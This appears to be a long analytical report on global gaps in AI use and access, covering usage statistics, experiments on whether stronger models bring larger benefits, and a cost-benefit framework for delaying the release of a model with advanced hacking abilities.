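Ranks can't show whether a gap is closing. Suppose the leading country goes from 30 messages per person to 33, while a poor country goes from 2.0 to 2.3 and overtakes nine others with similar use. The poor country has risen nine places, but its gap with the leader has grown from 28 messages per person to 30.7. A country can also rise only if another falls, so some countries will rise whenever the ranking changes, even if the gap is widening.

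OpenAI had been more careful in May, when *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) said that the changes "reflect relative movement, not total usage". Haiti and the Dominican Republic each rose nine places in the quarter it covered, but the ten fastest climbers also included Japan and Austria, which are already rich.

Counting messages instead of users can also change the result. OpenAI found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. Messages from a country with many new users can therefore grow rapidly even if few more people sign up. The table gives an invented example of a rich country with steady use per person and a poor one whose users are becoming more active.

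| | Rich country | Poor country | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per 100 people | 40, then 44 | 10, then 12 | Widens from 30 to 32 |
| Messages per user | 50, then 50 | 20, then 30 | Narrows from 30 to 20 |
| Messages per person | 20, then 22 | 2, then 3.6 | Ratio falls from 10 to 6.1, but the difference grows from 18 to 18.4 |

Microsoft could truthfully report that the gap between these two countries was widening, and OpenAI that the poorer one was catching up in messages relative to the richer one. The companies also cover different places and products. Microsoft's figures include Russia and Iran, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, and they don't change when people switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot.

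Claude use has also become less equal between countries. If each country's use per person is added up, the top 20 countries' share of the total rose from 45 to 48 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026). Business Data Solutions' summary of that report, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), gives a rise from 0.46 to 0.50 in the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when use per person is equal everywhere and approaches 1 when one country accounts for all of it. Anthropic found almost no change in the previous three months, so this is not yet a long trend.

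The evidence therefore favours Microsoft's conclusion. Poorer countries are gaining users at about the same relative rate as richer ones, which leaves them further behind in percentage points. In OpenAI's data, some poorer countries are overtaking others in ChatGPT messages. To show that the gap is closing, OpenAI would have to publish users or messages per person in rich and poor countries over time.

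### Whether income predicts use in middle-income countries

The link Anthropic found between income and Claude use may not be equally strong in all countries. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) divided the 114 countries in Anthropic's data into three equal groups by income and estimated the link in each. Income that was 1 percent higher went with 0.76 percent more Claude use in the poorest group, 0.44 percent more in the middle group and 0.63 percent more in the richest. Across all 114 countries, it went with 0.69 percent more.

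Strauss concludes that income is a weak predictor of AI use in middle-income countries, and that countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Thailand are adopting AI "beyond what their income predicts". Such countries could therefore raise adoption through education, internet infrastructure and English teaching without waiting to become richer.

But even at 0.44, income predicts substantial differences in use within the middle group. GDP per working-age person in this group ranges from $9,273 in South Africa to $38,209 in Poland, which is 4.1 times as much. At 0.44, Poland would be expected to have 1.9 times South Africa's use per person, compared with 2.7 times at 0.69.

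The estimate for the middle group must also be much less precise than the one for all 114 countries. Anthropic's 95 percent confidence interval was 0.61 to 0.77, or about 0.08 either side. Suppose the countries are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale of income and vary equally around the trend. The middle group then has a third of the countries and a third of the income range, which makes the interval wider by a factor of

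3 × √3 = 5.2

That gives 0.44 plus or minus 0.42, or a range of 0.02 to 0.86. The true relationship in middle-income countries could be almost zero or the same as everywhere else. Strauss also calculated an interval that allows for differences between the groups. It runs from 0.33 to 0.74 and includes Anthropic's estimate.

A flatter slope shows that richer countries within the group have less of an advantage over poorer ones. It doesn't show that these countries use AI more than their income predicts, because a flat line can lie above or below the trend for all countries. Testing that claim would require comparing each country's actual use with the level that the trend predicts.

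Microsoft's data provide a rough check using a different measure, the share of working-age people who use AI. In the first quarter of 2026, that share was 31.0 percent in Poland and 23.1 percent in South Africa, according to IT-Online. Poland's rate was only 1.3 times South Africa's, although a share of users would normally vary less between countries than a count of conversations. Thailand is at least as rich as South Africa by Strauss's classification, but its rate was only 12.4 percent. This supports the view that factors other than income matter a lot in these countries. It also makes Thailand a poor example of a country that uses AI more than its income would predict.

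Strauss has a stronger case against predictions of economic divergence. A comparison of countries at one moment can show that richer ones use more AI, but not that AI will make living standards diverge, because that also depends on how much each country gains from using it.

### Gaps within countries

National averages hide differences between people, and company data can show only some of these. OpenAI reports use by age, first name and location, but not by income or education.

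ChatGPT's users are young, especially in India. People aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of the country's messages, and those aged 18 to 34 sent about 80 percent, according to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026). India's young population would produce some of this skew even if every age group used ChatGPT equally. Students may also send more messages than other users.

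Older people are catching up in most countries. Over the year to mid-2026, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and the Czech Republic. These figures include only users who gave their age. The share would also rise if young workers moved to company accounts, which Signals doesn't cover.

OpenAI estimates gender differences in use by classifying first names as typically feminine or masculine. Users with typically feminine names now account for most use worldwide. They send more messages than those with masculine names in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia. The share of use by people with masculine names is highest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, DR Congo and Mali. Several of these countries are poor, so national figures that suggest broader access there could mostly reflect use by men. OpenAI omits countries where it can't classify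 the names of at least half its users, and shared family accounts could distort the results further.

The closest evidence on income in the company data comes from American states. A state with 1 percent higher GDP per person had 1.8 percent higher Claude use. This relationship is steeper than the one between countries, but states varied much more around the trend. The state data also don't show that rich individuals use Claude more. Washington, DC, for example, has a high income and many people who edit documents for a living, and the heaviest users there could be junior staff on modest salaries.

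States have been converging, even as countries have not. Their Gini coefficient fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. Anthropic estimated how long full convergence would take with a simple model:

next quarter's AUI = (this quarter's AUI)^β

If β is less than 1, every state moves towards an AUI of 1. A direct comparison of the two periods gave a β of about 0.77. At that rate, a state with an AUI of 2 would fall to 1.7 in one quarter, and most of the differences between states would disappear in just over two years.

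This method exaggerates convergence, because a state that scored too high by chance in August would probably score lower in November even if nothing had changed. Anthropic reduced the problem by using each state's mix of occupations to predict its August score. That raised β to between 0.86 and 0.89, which implies that convergence would take four to five years. Three months later, convergence had slowed, and the estimate was five to nine years.

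Anthropic also estimates how many years of education someone would need to understand each prompt. The average fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years between November 2025 and February 2026. This could mean that less educated people were starting to use Claude, or that educated users were asking simpler questions, since Anthropic also saw more personal questions about topics such as sports and home maintenance.

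Surveys can measure income and education directly by asking a representative sample of people. They can also include people who use several AI products, or none. But people may forget occasional use or not realise that a feature in their search engine is AI. Results also depend on whether a survey asks if people have used AI in the past week or ever. Online surveys leave out many of the people least likely to use AI.

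Finding out who pays is particularly difficult because subscribers are rare. Plus and Pro subscribers made up about 4 percent of ChatGPT users in late 2025. If half of adults used ChatGPT, a survey of 1,000 adults would include about 20 subscribers, an average of four in each fifth of the income distribution. A survey would need about 20,000 adults to find 400 subscribers, unless it recruited extra subscribers.

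The questions also have to separate people who pay for a better tier from people who get one without spending their own money, such as an Indian with a free year of ChatGPT Go, a student with Google's free Pro plan or an engineer whose employer covers the bill. Asking which plan people have, what it costs and who pays for it would show how far subscriptions depend on income and how far free offers reach people who couldn't afford a subscription.

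### Separating tiers from everything else

Many people in poor countries lack the basics they need to use AI, so low use there doesn't show that prices or country lists are keeping people out. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people don't have what they need to take part in the AI economy. The table uses figures from Microsoft's first-quarter report.

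| | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.79. Dividing by people with basic digital skills gives 39 and 32 percent, a ratio of 1.2. Differences in internet access and basic digital skills therefore account for much of the gap between the regions, before anyone has to choose a plan. The remaining gap includes any effects of price, availability, language, age and type of work.

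These ratios are only a rough guide. Microsoft uses internet access to calculate the diffusion rate, so the two figures are not independent. The skills and internet figures also cover the whole population rather than people aged 15 to 64. The causes overlap too, since an affordable service may give people a reason to learn digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions as obstacles, which are harder to measure than electricity.

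Rich countries provide further evidence that access terms don't determine how many people use AI. Americans usually get new products first and face low prices relative to their income, yet the United States ranked 21st in AI use in the second quarter. France, where some products arrive late because it is in the EU, had a usage rate of 49.6 percent. Hungary was slightly ahead of the United States in the first quarter, despite a much lower average income.

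The kind of work people do can strongly affect how much they use AI, even where access terms are the same. American states share the same list prices, supported products and main language. Yet Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use between states. If two countries differed in their mix of jobs, the resulting gap in use could easily be mistaken for an effect of price.

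But national rates could also hide real effects of tiers. Microsoft may count someone as an AI user even if their free chatbot isn't good enough for their work. These effects are also harder to measure because people use the same tier differently, as OpenAI found when it compared reasoning use among Plus subscribers in different countries.

Changes in access terms offer a better test than comparisons of countries. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 and took months to extend it to the rest of the world. Researchers could compare countries that got the plan early with similar ones that were still waiting:

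effect of the plan = change in use in early countries − change in use in waiting countries

If use rose by 3 percentage points in the countries that got Go early and by 2 points in the others, Go would have added about 1 point. This assumes that use would have grown equally in both groups without Go, which is doubtful if OpenAI chose the early countries because it expected rapid growth there. In India, free offers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity also overlapped, so researchers could not attribute a rise in total AI use to Go alone.

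Offering the discount to randomly chosen people within one country would avoid both problems. The people who did and didn't get the offer would have similar electricity, internet access and jobs on average. OpenAI could see how many people started using ChatGPT because of the lower price and how many existing users simply paid less. Following both groups for a year would also show whether the new users stayed after the discount ended.

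## Testing whether better access brings larger benefits

To find out who benefits from AI, researchers have to compare people who have access with similar people who don't, because usage figures don't measure benefits. For frontier models, the best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, because companies publish the security flaws they find and outsiders can count them.

### What early access did for Glasswing members

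Mosk counted the flaws that 13 Glasswing members disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026. Disclosures were rising elsewhere too, so Mosk compared the members' change with that of excluded firms, as researchers could do for countries that got ChatGPT Go early. This method is called difference-in-differences. Because the members disclosed far more flaws than other firms to begin with, he compared rates of growth:

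effect = (members' flaws after ÷ before) ÷ (excluded firms' flaws after ÷ before)

Suppose a member goes from 30 flaws a month to 90, while an excluded firm goes from 4 to 6. The excluded firm's 50% rise suggests that the member's count would have reached 45 without access, so access doubled it to 90.

The excluded group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's ownership rule kept out throughout the period. Adding Russian firms made no difference because they had disclosed only 10 flaws. Relative to the Chinese firms, members' disclosures rose by 36 flaws per firm per month, or about 120 percent of the earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra disclosures were not mostly trivial.

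The method assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the new model. Mosk found no significant difference in growth before members got the model, and no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. But the groups are very different. The average Chinese firm disclosed less than one flaw a month, and five companies, mostly router makers, accounted for about two-thirds of the Chinese total. When Mosk limited the Chinese group to 27 well-known technology firms, the increase was about 90 percent.

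A second comparison used 26 large firms outside China, including security companies, chip makers and banks. It ends in May because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June. Members' disclosures rose by about 40 percent relative to these firms, though this estimate is less certain. The figure is smaller partly because it covers only the first two months, when the increase over the Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became.

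The 26 firms also had access to better substitutes. On a test of writing working exploits, Claude Mythos Preview achieved 57 percent of the goals, compared with 41 percent for OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The 40 percent figure is therefore a better guide to what a frontier model adds for a company that already has the best public models.

Direct access may not explain the whole increase. Flaws credited to members' own security teams rose eightfold but made up only about a third of the additional disclosures. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Some of these reports may have come from Mythos, since a flaw that Anthropic found in Google's code would count as an outside report. Others may have come from people using public models.

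### Who gained from the extra discoveries

Mosk also used the records of 7,237 independent researchers whom Glasswing left out to measure how much they had shifted their work to other companies' code. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code in 2024 reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code and were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

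The 57 percent decline was small in absolute terms. Most researchers find few flaws, so it amounted to about one fewer flaw every two years for those who had mainly worked on members' code. Some of the decline may also have begun before the launch. Mosk couldn't observe researchers' earnings, so moving to other code could have left them better or worse off. The move probably helped users of that code, because experienced researchers gave it more attention.

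For everyone else, the main question is whether there were fewer attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of members' newly disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the share can fall without any drop in attacks if members disclose more flaws. If disclosures rose from 1,000 to 2,200 and attackers still exploited 14, the share would fall from 1.4 to 0.6 percent, but users would be no safer from those 14.

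This seems to be what happened. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably relative to the large firms outside China, and Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive". The result is still useful, because publishing a flaw can help attackers and there is no sign that the extra disclosures did so. A fall in attacks may also take longer to appear. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared many of the exploits they used in mid-2026, and exploited flaws are so rare that six months of data could miss a moderate change.

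The count covers only flaws that companies disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished, whereas the 13 firms together disclosed about 470 more a month than expected. Companies did not take longer to fix the flaws they disclosed, but many undisclosed flaws could still be waiting to be fixed. The data also do not show when hospitals installed the fixes, only when companies released them.

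Two other limits make the result hard to apply elsewhere. Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers, which can afford staff to check and fix the flaws a model finds. China's disclosure rules affect how many flaws its firms publish, because the firms must report flaws to the government within two days and are allowed to share little abroad.

Members clearly got a better way to find flaws. Their customers probably gained some protection, though nobody has yet measured it in fewer attacks.

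### Whether a better model improves everyday work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested work more common than searching operating systems for flaws. The study randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use either one of 13 models or no AI. They did tasks of about 26 minutes, such as evaluating a supplier's contract or revising a financial report. Each task paid $15, plus another $15 if an expert graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

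Having any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9, and people earned 81 percent more base pay per minute because they finished faster. The benefit of a newer model was smaller. Each year of progress cut the time by about 8 percent, or two minutes on a 25-minute task.

Even the 8 percent may overstate what a newer model adds. The analysis treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. If all 13 models had saved the same amount of time, the analysis could still have shown a downward trend in time taken, from people without AI to those with the newest model.

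On analytical tasks, the models working alone scored between about 3.3 and 6 for quality, and those trained with more computation did better. But people using the models scored about 4.35 on average, whichever model they had. The users improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

Merali concludes that people brought the work closer to their own standard. A 5 earned the same bonus as a 7, so they had little reason to aim for a 7, but that can't explain an average below 5. The rules may also have contributed by giving people a reason to rewrite a good answer, since work that looked as if a bot had written it could go unpaid.

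An earlier experiment did find that professional translators worked better with stronger models. Merali (2024) gave each of 300 translators one of 13 models or none. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, they worked 12.3 percent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much results typically vary between people.) The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so better models narrowed the gap between workers.

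Sharp and colleagues warn that this kind of levelling may not last. It appears in studies where people use AI as a tool, but agents that manage a whole process need much less input from the worker. A less skilled translator who gains from a better AI assistant could still lose the job to an agent.

Direct comparisons of free and paid plans are rare. In *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025), 18 people did programming tasks with models from ChatGPT's free tier and 18 with models from its paid tier. The paid models had no clear advantage. However, a study this small could easily miss a useful difference, and the researchers did not assign the models purely at random.

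All these experiments used models that are now old, through chat windows with few tools. In Merali's 2025 experiment, AI brought no clear gain on tasks that required several steps in other software, the kind of work agents now do. The results are therefore better evidence of how people use a chatbot's answers than of what today's plans are worth.

Better access may have made such a difference in Glasswing partly because Mythos Preview could search code, test its ideas and write a report with little help, so its users depended less on their own skill. *Artificial Effort* (2026) likewise found that when models did tasks from economics experiments by themselves, accuracy varied substantially and depended mostly on the model's tier. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then rewrites it will probably gain less from a better model than a company that lets an agent finish the job.

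### Bargaining against a better model

In a negotiation, one side can gain from a better model at the other's expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace where AI agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents first interviewed the employees, then negotiated without consulting them.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know about the difference.

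People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. These differences were 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for the same broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

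The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A customer on a cheap plan may therefore never learn that a better agent would have got a better price.

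The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading household items with colleagues. The experiment also compared only the top and bottom of one company's range, so it provides little evidence about smaller differences or about models from different companies.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested both in 9,840 simulated negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, the seller didn't, and they had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The deal created a surplus, the total profit for the two sides to divide.

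Stronger models created more surplus. The top models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay, and the weakest achieved 91.0 percent. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the top models never did. Software that checks whether a contract is profitable before anyone signs it could prevent many of those losses without a better model.

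Within one company's range, a stronger model usually got a larger share of the surplus. For example, when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Between companies, a model's strength was a poor predictor of its share. When selling to other companies' top models, Alibaba's top Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the surplus, while Google's Gemini kept 48 percent.

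Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Each agent's instructions stated how much each side would lose from delay, and those losses accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's settings could explain. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. These results are compatible because an agent can sound tough without being able to wait. A user on a cheap plan might therefore make up some of the disadvantage by giving an agent more time to find a deal.

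The size of a purchase determines whether a better agent is worth paying for. A more expensive plan pays for itself through lower prices if

monthly spending through the agent > extra cost of the plan ÷ share of the price saved

A $100 monthly plan costs $80 more than a $20 one. If the better agent saves 12 percent, as in Project Deal, the user has to spend about $670 a month through it to recover the difference. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller disadvantage with earlier models. Buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2 percent more to sellers with strong ones. At that rate, the user would have to spend $4,000 a month. A company's purchasing department easily exceeds either figure, but most households would not reach even the lower one. Better agents could therefore save the most money for those who already spend the most.

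Many people also don't use the AI help available to them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargained in groups of three and could get help from an AI advisor, a coach, or a delegate that could act for them. The delegate brought the highest gains, but 28 to 38 percent of people who could use AI never used it to make a proposal.

### Trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Trials in poorer countries have mostly tested whether AI helps at all, rather than whether a better model helps more. The main ones used GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so they are out of date as tests of a model, but they are still useful for showing who gains when people with different resources get the same tool.

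Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. The typical participant was already fairly privileged; the median owner was 26 and had a college degree. A randomly chosen group got free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. Both groups received reminders.

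On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on sales and profits. But it lowered them by nearly 10 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and may have raised them by about 15 percent for those above it. The evidence for the gain is weaker, and the gain could be due to chance.

If both effects are real, the same free tool made the owners less equal. Suppose one business earns 10,000 shillings a month and another earns 30,000. If the first loses 10 percent and the second gains 15 percent, they earn 9,000 and 34,500, so the second now earns 3.8 times as much as the first, up from 3 times.

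In 2024, the researchers thought this difference arose because struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that neither the questions nor the advice explains it, and points instead to which suggestions the owners chose to follow. A more capable model would not necessarily help them choose better. An owner with little spare cash may need someone to say which of five reasonable ideas is too risky to try.

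Students in a Nigerian study had much more support. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an after-school English program in nine public schools in Benin City. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs on Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers with three days of training supervised them and supplied prompts that told the model to teach rather than simply give answers.

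Among students who volunteered for the program, those randomly chosen to take part scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who weren't. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the regular end-of-term exam, which covered the whole year. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every result. This confirms the calculations but doesn't test the study's design.

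Students at every level gained on average. Girls, who had started behind, gained more than boys, which narrowed the gap between them. The program widened the gaps by grades and family income, because students with better grades and those from richer families gained more than their peers. It reached only schools with computer labs.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from AI. The chosen students got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and a human tutor or a good textbook might have helped them too. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the gain equalled 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling, but that figure is large partly because students there usually learn little in a year. Their cost estimate implies about $50 a student. Copilot was free, so a cheaper model would not have reduced that cost.

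Teachers may not always be necessary. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which students who used an AI maths tutor alone on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations. But how the tutor behaves can matter a great deal.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial that tested this directly with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose GPT-4 was instructed to give hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. Both groups used the same model, so a comparison of access tiers would not have shown the difference.

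The harm does not always occur, even without such instructions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. Those with access learned more in the same amount of time, and a smaller gain remained after they lost access. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking for information.

### Absolute and relative benefit

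How much a person gains from AI can depend on what access their competitors have. The table gives invented monthly earnings for the programmer in Lagos who bids against a rival in Boston.

| Model the Lagos programmer has | Rival has a basic model | Rival has the best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $800 |
| Basic | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| Best | $1,400 | $1,250 |

If the rival has a basic model, getting one too is worth $300 a month to the programmer, and upgrading to the best model is worth another $200. These are absolute benefits because the programmer earns more than before. If only the rival upgrades, the programmer loses $200 despite having the same model, which is a relative disadvantage. If both upgrade, the programmer gains only $50, so most of the $200 gain came from having a better model than the rival.

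Researchers can test whether any access helps by comparing people who have a model with people who have none, as in Kenya and Nigeria. Access often helps, but whether it does depends on the person and the support they get. Testing whether frontier access helps more requires giving similar people models of different strength. The evidence that stronger models help more is strong for finding software flaws and weak for office work, where nobody has yet published a comparable test of current agents.

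The effect of a rival's access is the hardest to measure, because researchers have to change one person's model and watch what happens to someone else. Project Deal comes closest to measuring it. Buyers paid $2.68 more when the seller had Opus instead of Haiku, and $2.45 less when they had Opus themselves. If both sides upgraded, the price would hardly change, even though each would have a reason to pay for the better model.

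Glasswing could also have harmed companies that were left out, if attackers turned to their products or customers switched to safer ones. Mosk's data can't yet show either, because researchers usually detect attacks on Chinese products months after a flaw becomes public, and the study doesn't cover sales. Some excluded companies may have benefited from outside researchers who switched to studying their code.

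Competition matters more in some uses of AI than in others. A student in Benin City who learns English with a basic model loses nothing when a student in London gets a better tutor, unless both later apply for the same university place.

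## Weighing a safety delay against the benefits it withholds

A developer that has finished a model with dangerous abilities can release it now, later or never. Waiting keeps the model from attackers, but also from the much larger number of people who would have used it to study, write or repair software. Judging whether a delay is worthwhile requires estimating both effects.

### What a delay costs and what it prevents

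The cost of waiting is

benefits lost = people excluded × monthly value to each × months of delay

The monthly value is only what the new model adds to the one people already have. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. Someone who gets every model four months late is therefore behind by about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

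On the other side of the comparison,

harm avoided = monthly damage attackers would do with the model × months of delay

A delay protects people only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. If a developer waits ten months but criminals can download an equivalent after six, it gives up ten months of benefits for six months of protection. Both the harm a delay prevents and the benefits it withholds are limited to what the new model adds to existing ones. An attacker who could already write the same exploit with an older model, for example, gains nothing from the release.

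### How long attackers have to wait

Open-weight models are the best guide to this window, because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a public closed model first reached its score on a broad index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so a single figure of three months leaves out some variation.

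For a delay meant to prevent hacking, how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability matters more than how far they trail overall. In October 2026, Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the frontier in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight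 models released during most of 2025.

Open-weight models don't always lag further in hacking than in overall ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a closed model from February 2026, four months earlier, but judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so these tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

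For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable planning range. It could be somewhat too short, because these studies mostly measure from a closed model's public release, when its developer may already have had the model for weeks or months.

Waiting can also lengthen the window. If every open-weight model depended on distillation, delaying a model's release by a month would also delay its copies by a month. This effect seems limited, because Anthropic compares GLM-5.3's hacking abilities to those of Mythos Preview, which was never available to the public. However, Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, could have learned from other closed models.

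### A worked example

Suppose a new model would be worth $5 a month more than the current one to each of 20 million people. Each month of delay costs them $100 million together. Suppose attackers would use the new model to do $150 million of extra damage a month, and that they will have a comparable model in six months.

A two-month delay avoids $300 million of damage and costs $200 million, for a net gain of $100 million. The net gain peaks at $300 million with a six-month delay. Each month beyond that costs another $100 million and prevents no further damage, so a nine-month delay has no net gain.

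The table shows the net result in millions of dollars for delays of different lengths, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +100 | +300 | −300 |
| Attackers catch up in 3 months | +100 | −150 | −750 |
| The model is worth $8 a month to each person | −20 | −60 | −1,020 |
| Safeguards would stop 90 percent of the damage | −170 | −510 | −1,110 |

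A shorter window changes how long the delay should last, but a short delay is still worthwhile. Whether to wait at all depends on the model's value to users, and waiting stops being worthwhile once that value exceeds $7.50 a month. Safeguards change the decision even more easily. If they would stop more than a third of the damage and rarely block legitimate requests, the developer does better to release the model with safeguards than to wait.

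The damage estimate is the hardest number to defend. It might consist mostly of a 1 percent chance each month of a disaster costing $15 billion, which averages $150 million a month. If the chance is half a percent, the average falls to $75 million and any delay is a loss. If it is 5 percent, the average rises to $750 million and even a year's delay is worthwhile. Nobody has the data to tell which of these probabilities is right, so two careful people can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

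Measuring value in dollars also makes delays look less harmful when they fall on poor people. A rural clinic might be able to afford only 50 cents a month for a better model, even if the model would prevent several medication errors. Counting those errors separately would avoid treating the clinic's loss as almost nothing.

### The nine weeks from Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Ordinary customers waited 63 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June.

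The nine-week delay was not too long by this test, because it used up about half of the time available. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai at first held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Z.ai released the model in August, four to five months after Mythos Preview. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had "now arrived".

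It is harder to establish whether the delay was worthwhile. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a partial substitute for Mythos Preview, and AISI ranks both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. Because GPT-5.5 was available, customers lost less by waiting, but the delay also did less to hold back attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. Glasswing's members used the time to find and disclose many more flaws, though attacks have not measurably fallen so far.

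*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) re-examines a claim that the harm avoided was small. Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it.

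GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about what attackers would have done in April. By August, the companies with Mythos had spent four months fixing their software, and attackers in April would have faced it without those fixes. But Black October doesn't prove that they would have done harm, because disclosing a flaw is different from exploiting it. Lambert points out that an attack takes several steps. Someone with a working browser exploit must still get people to visit a website that contains it.

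### Matching access to capability

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that access should narrow as a system's capability, independence and potential for harm increase. They divide AI into three tiers:

| Tier | Users | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anonymous use and open weights allowed |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration and monitoring that tighten with capability |
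| Frontier | Vetted organisations | Logged, revocable access; no public weights |

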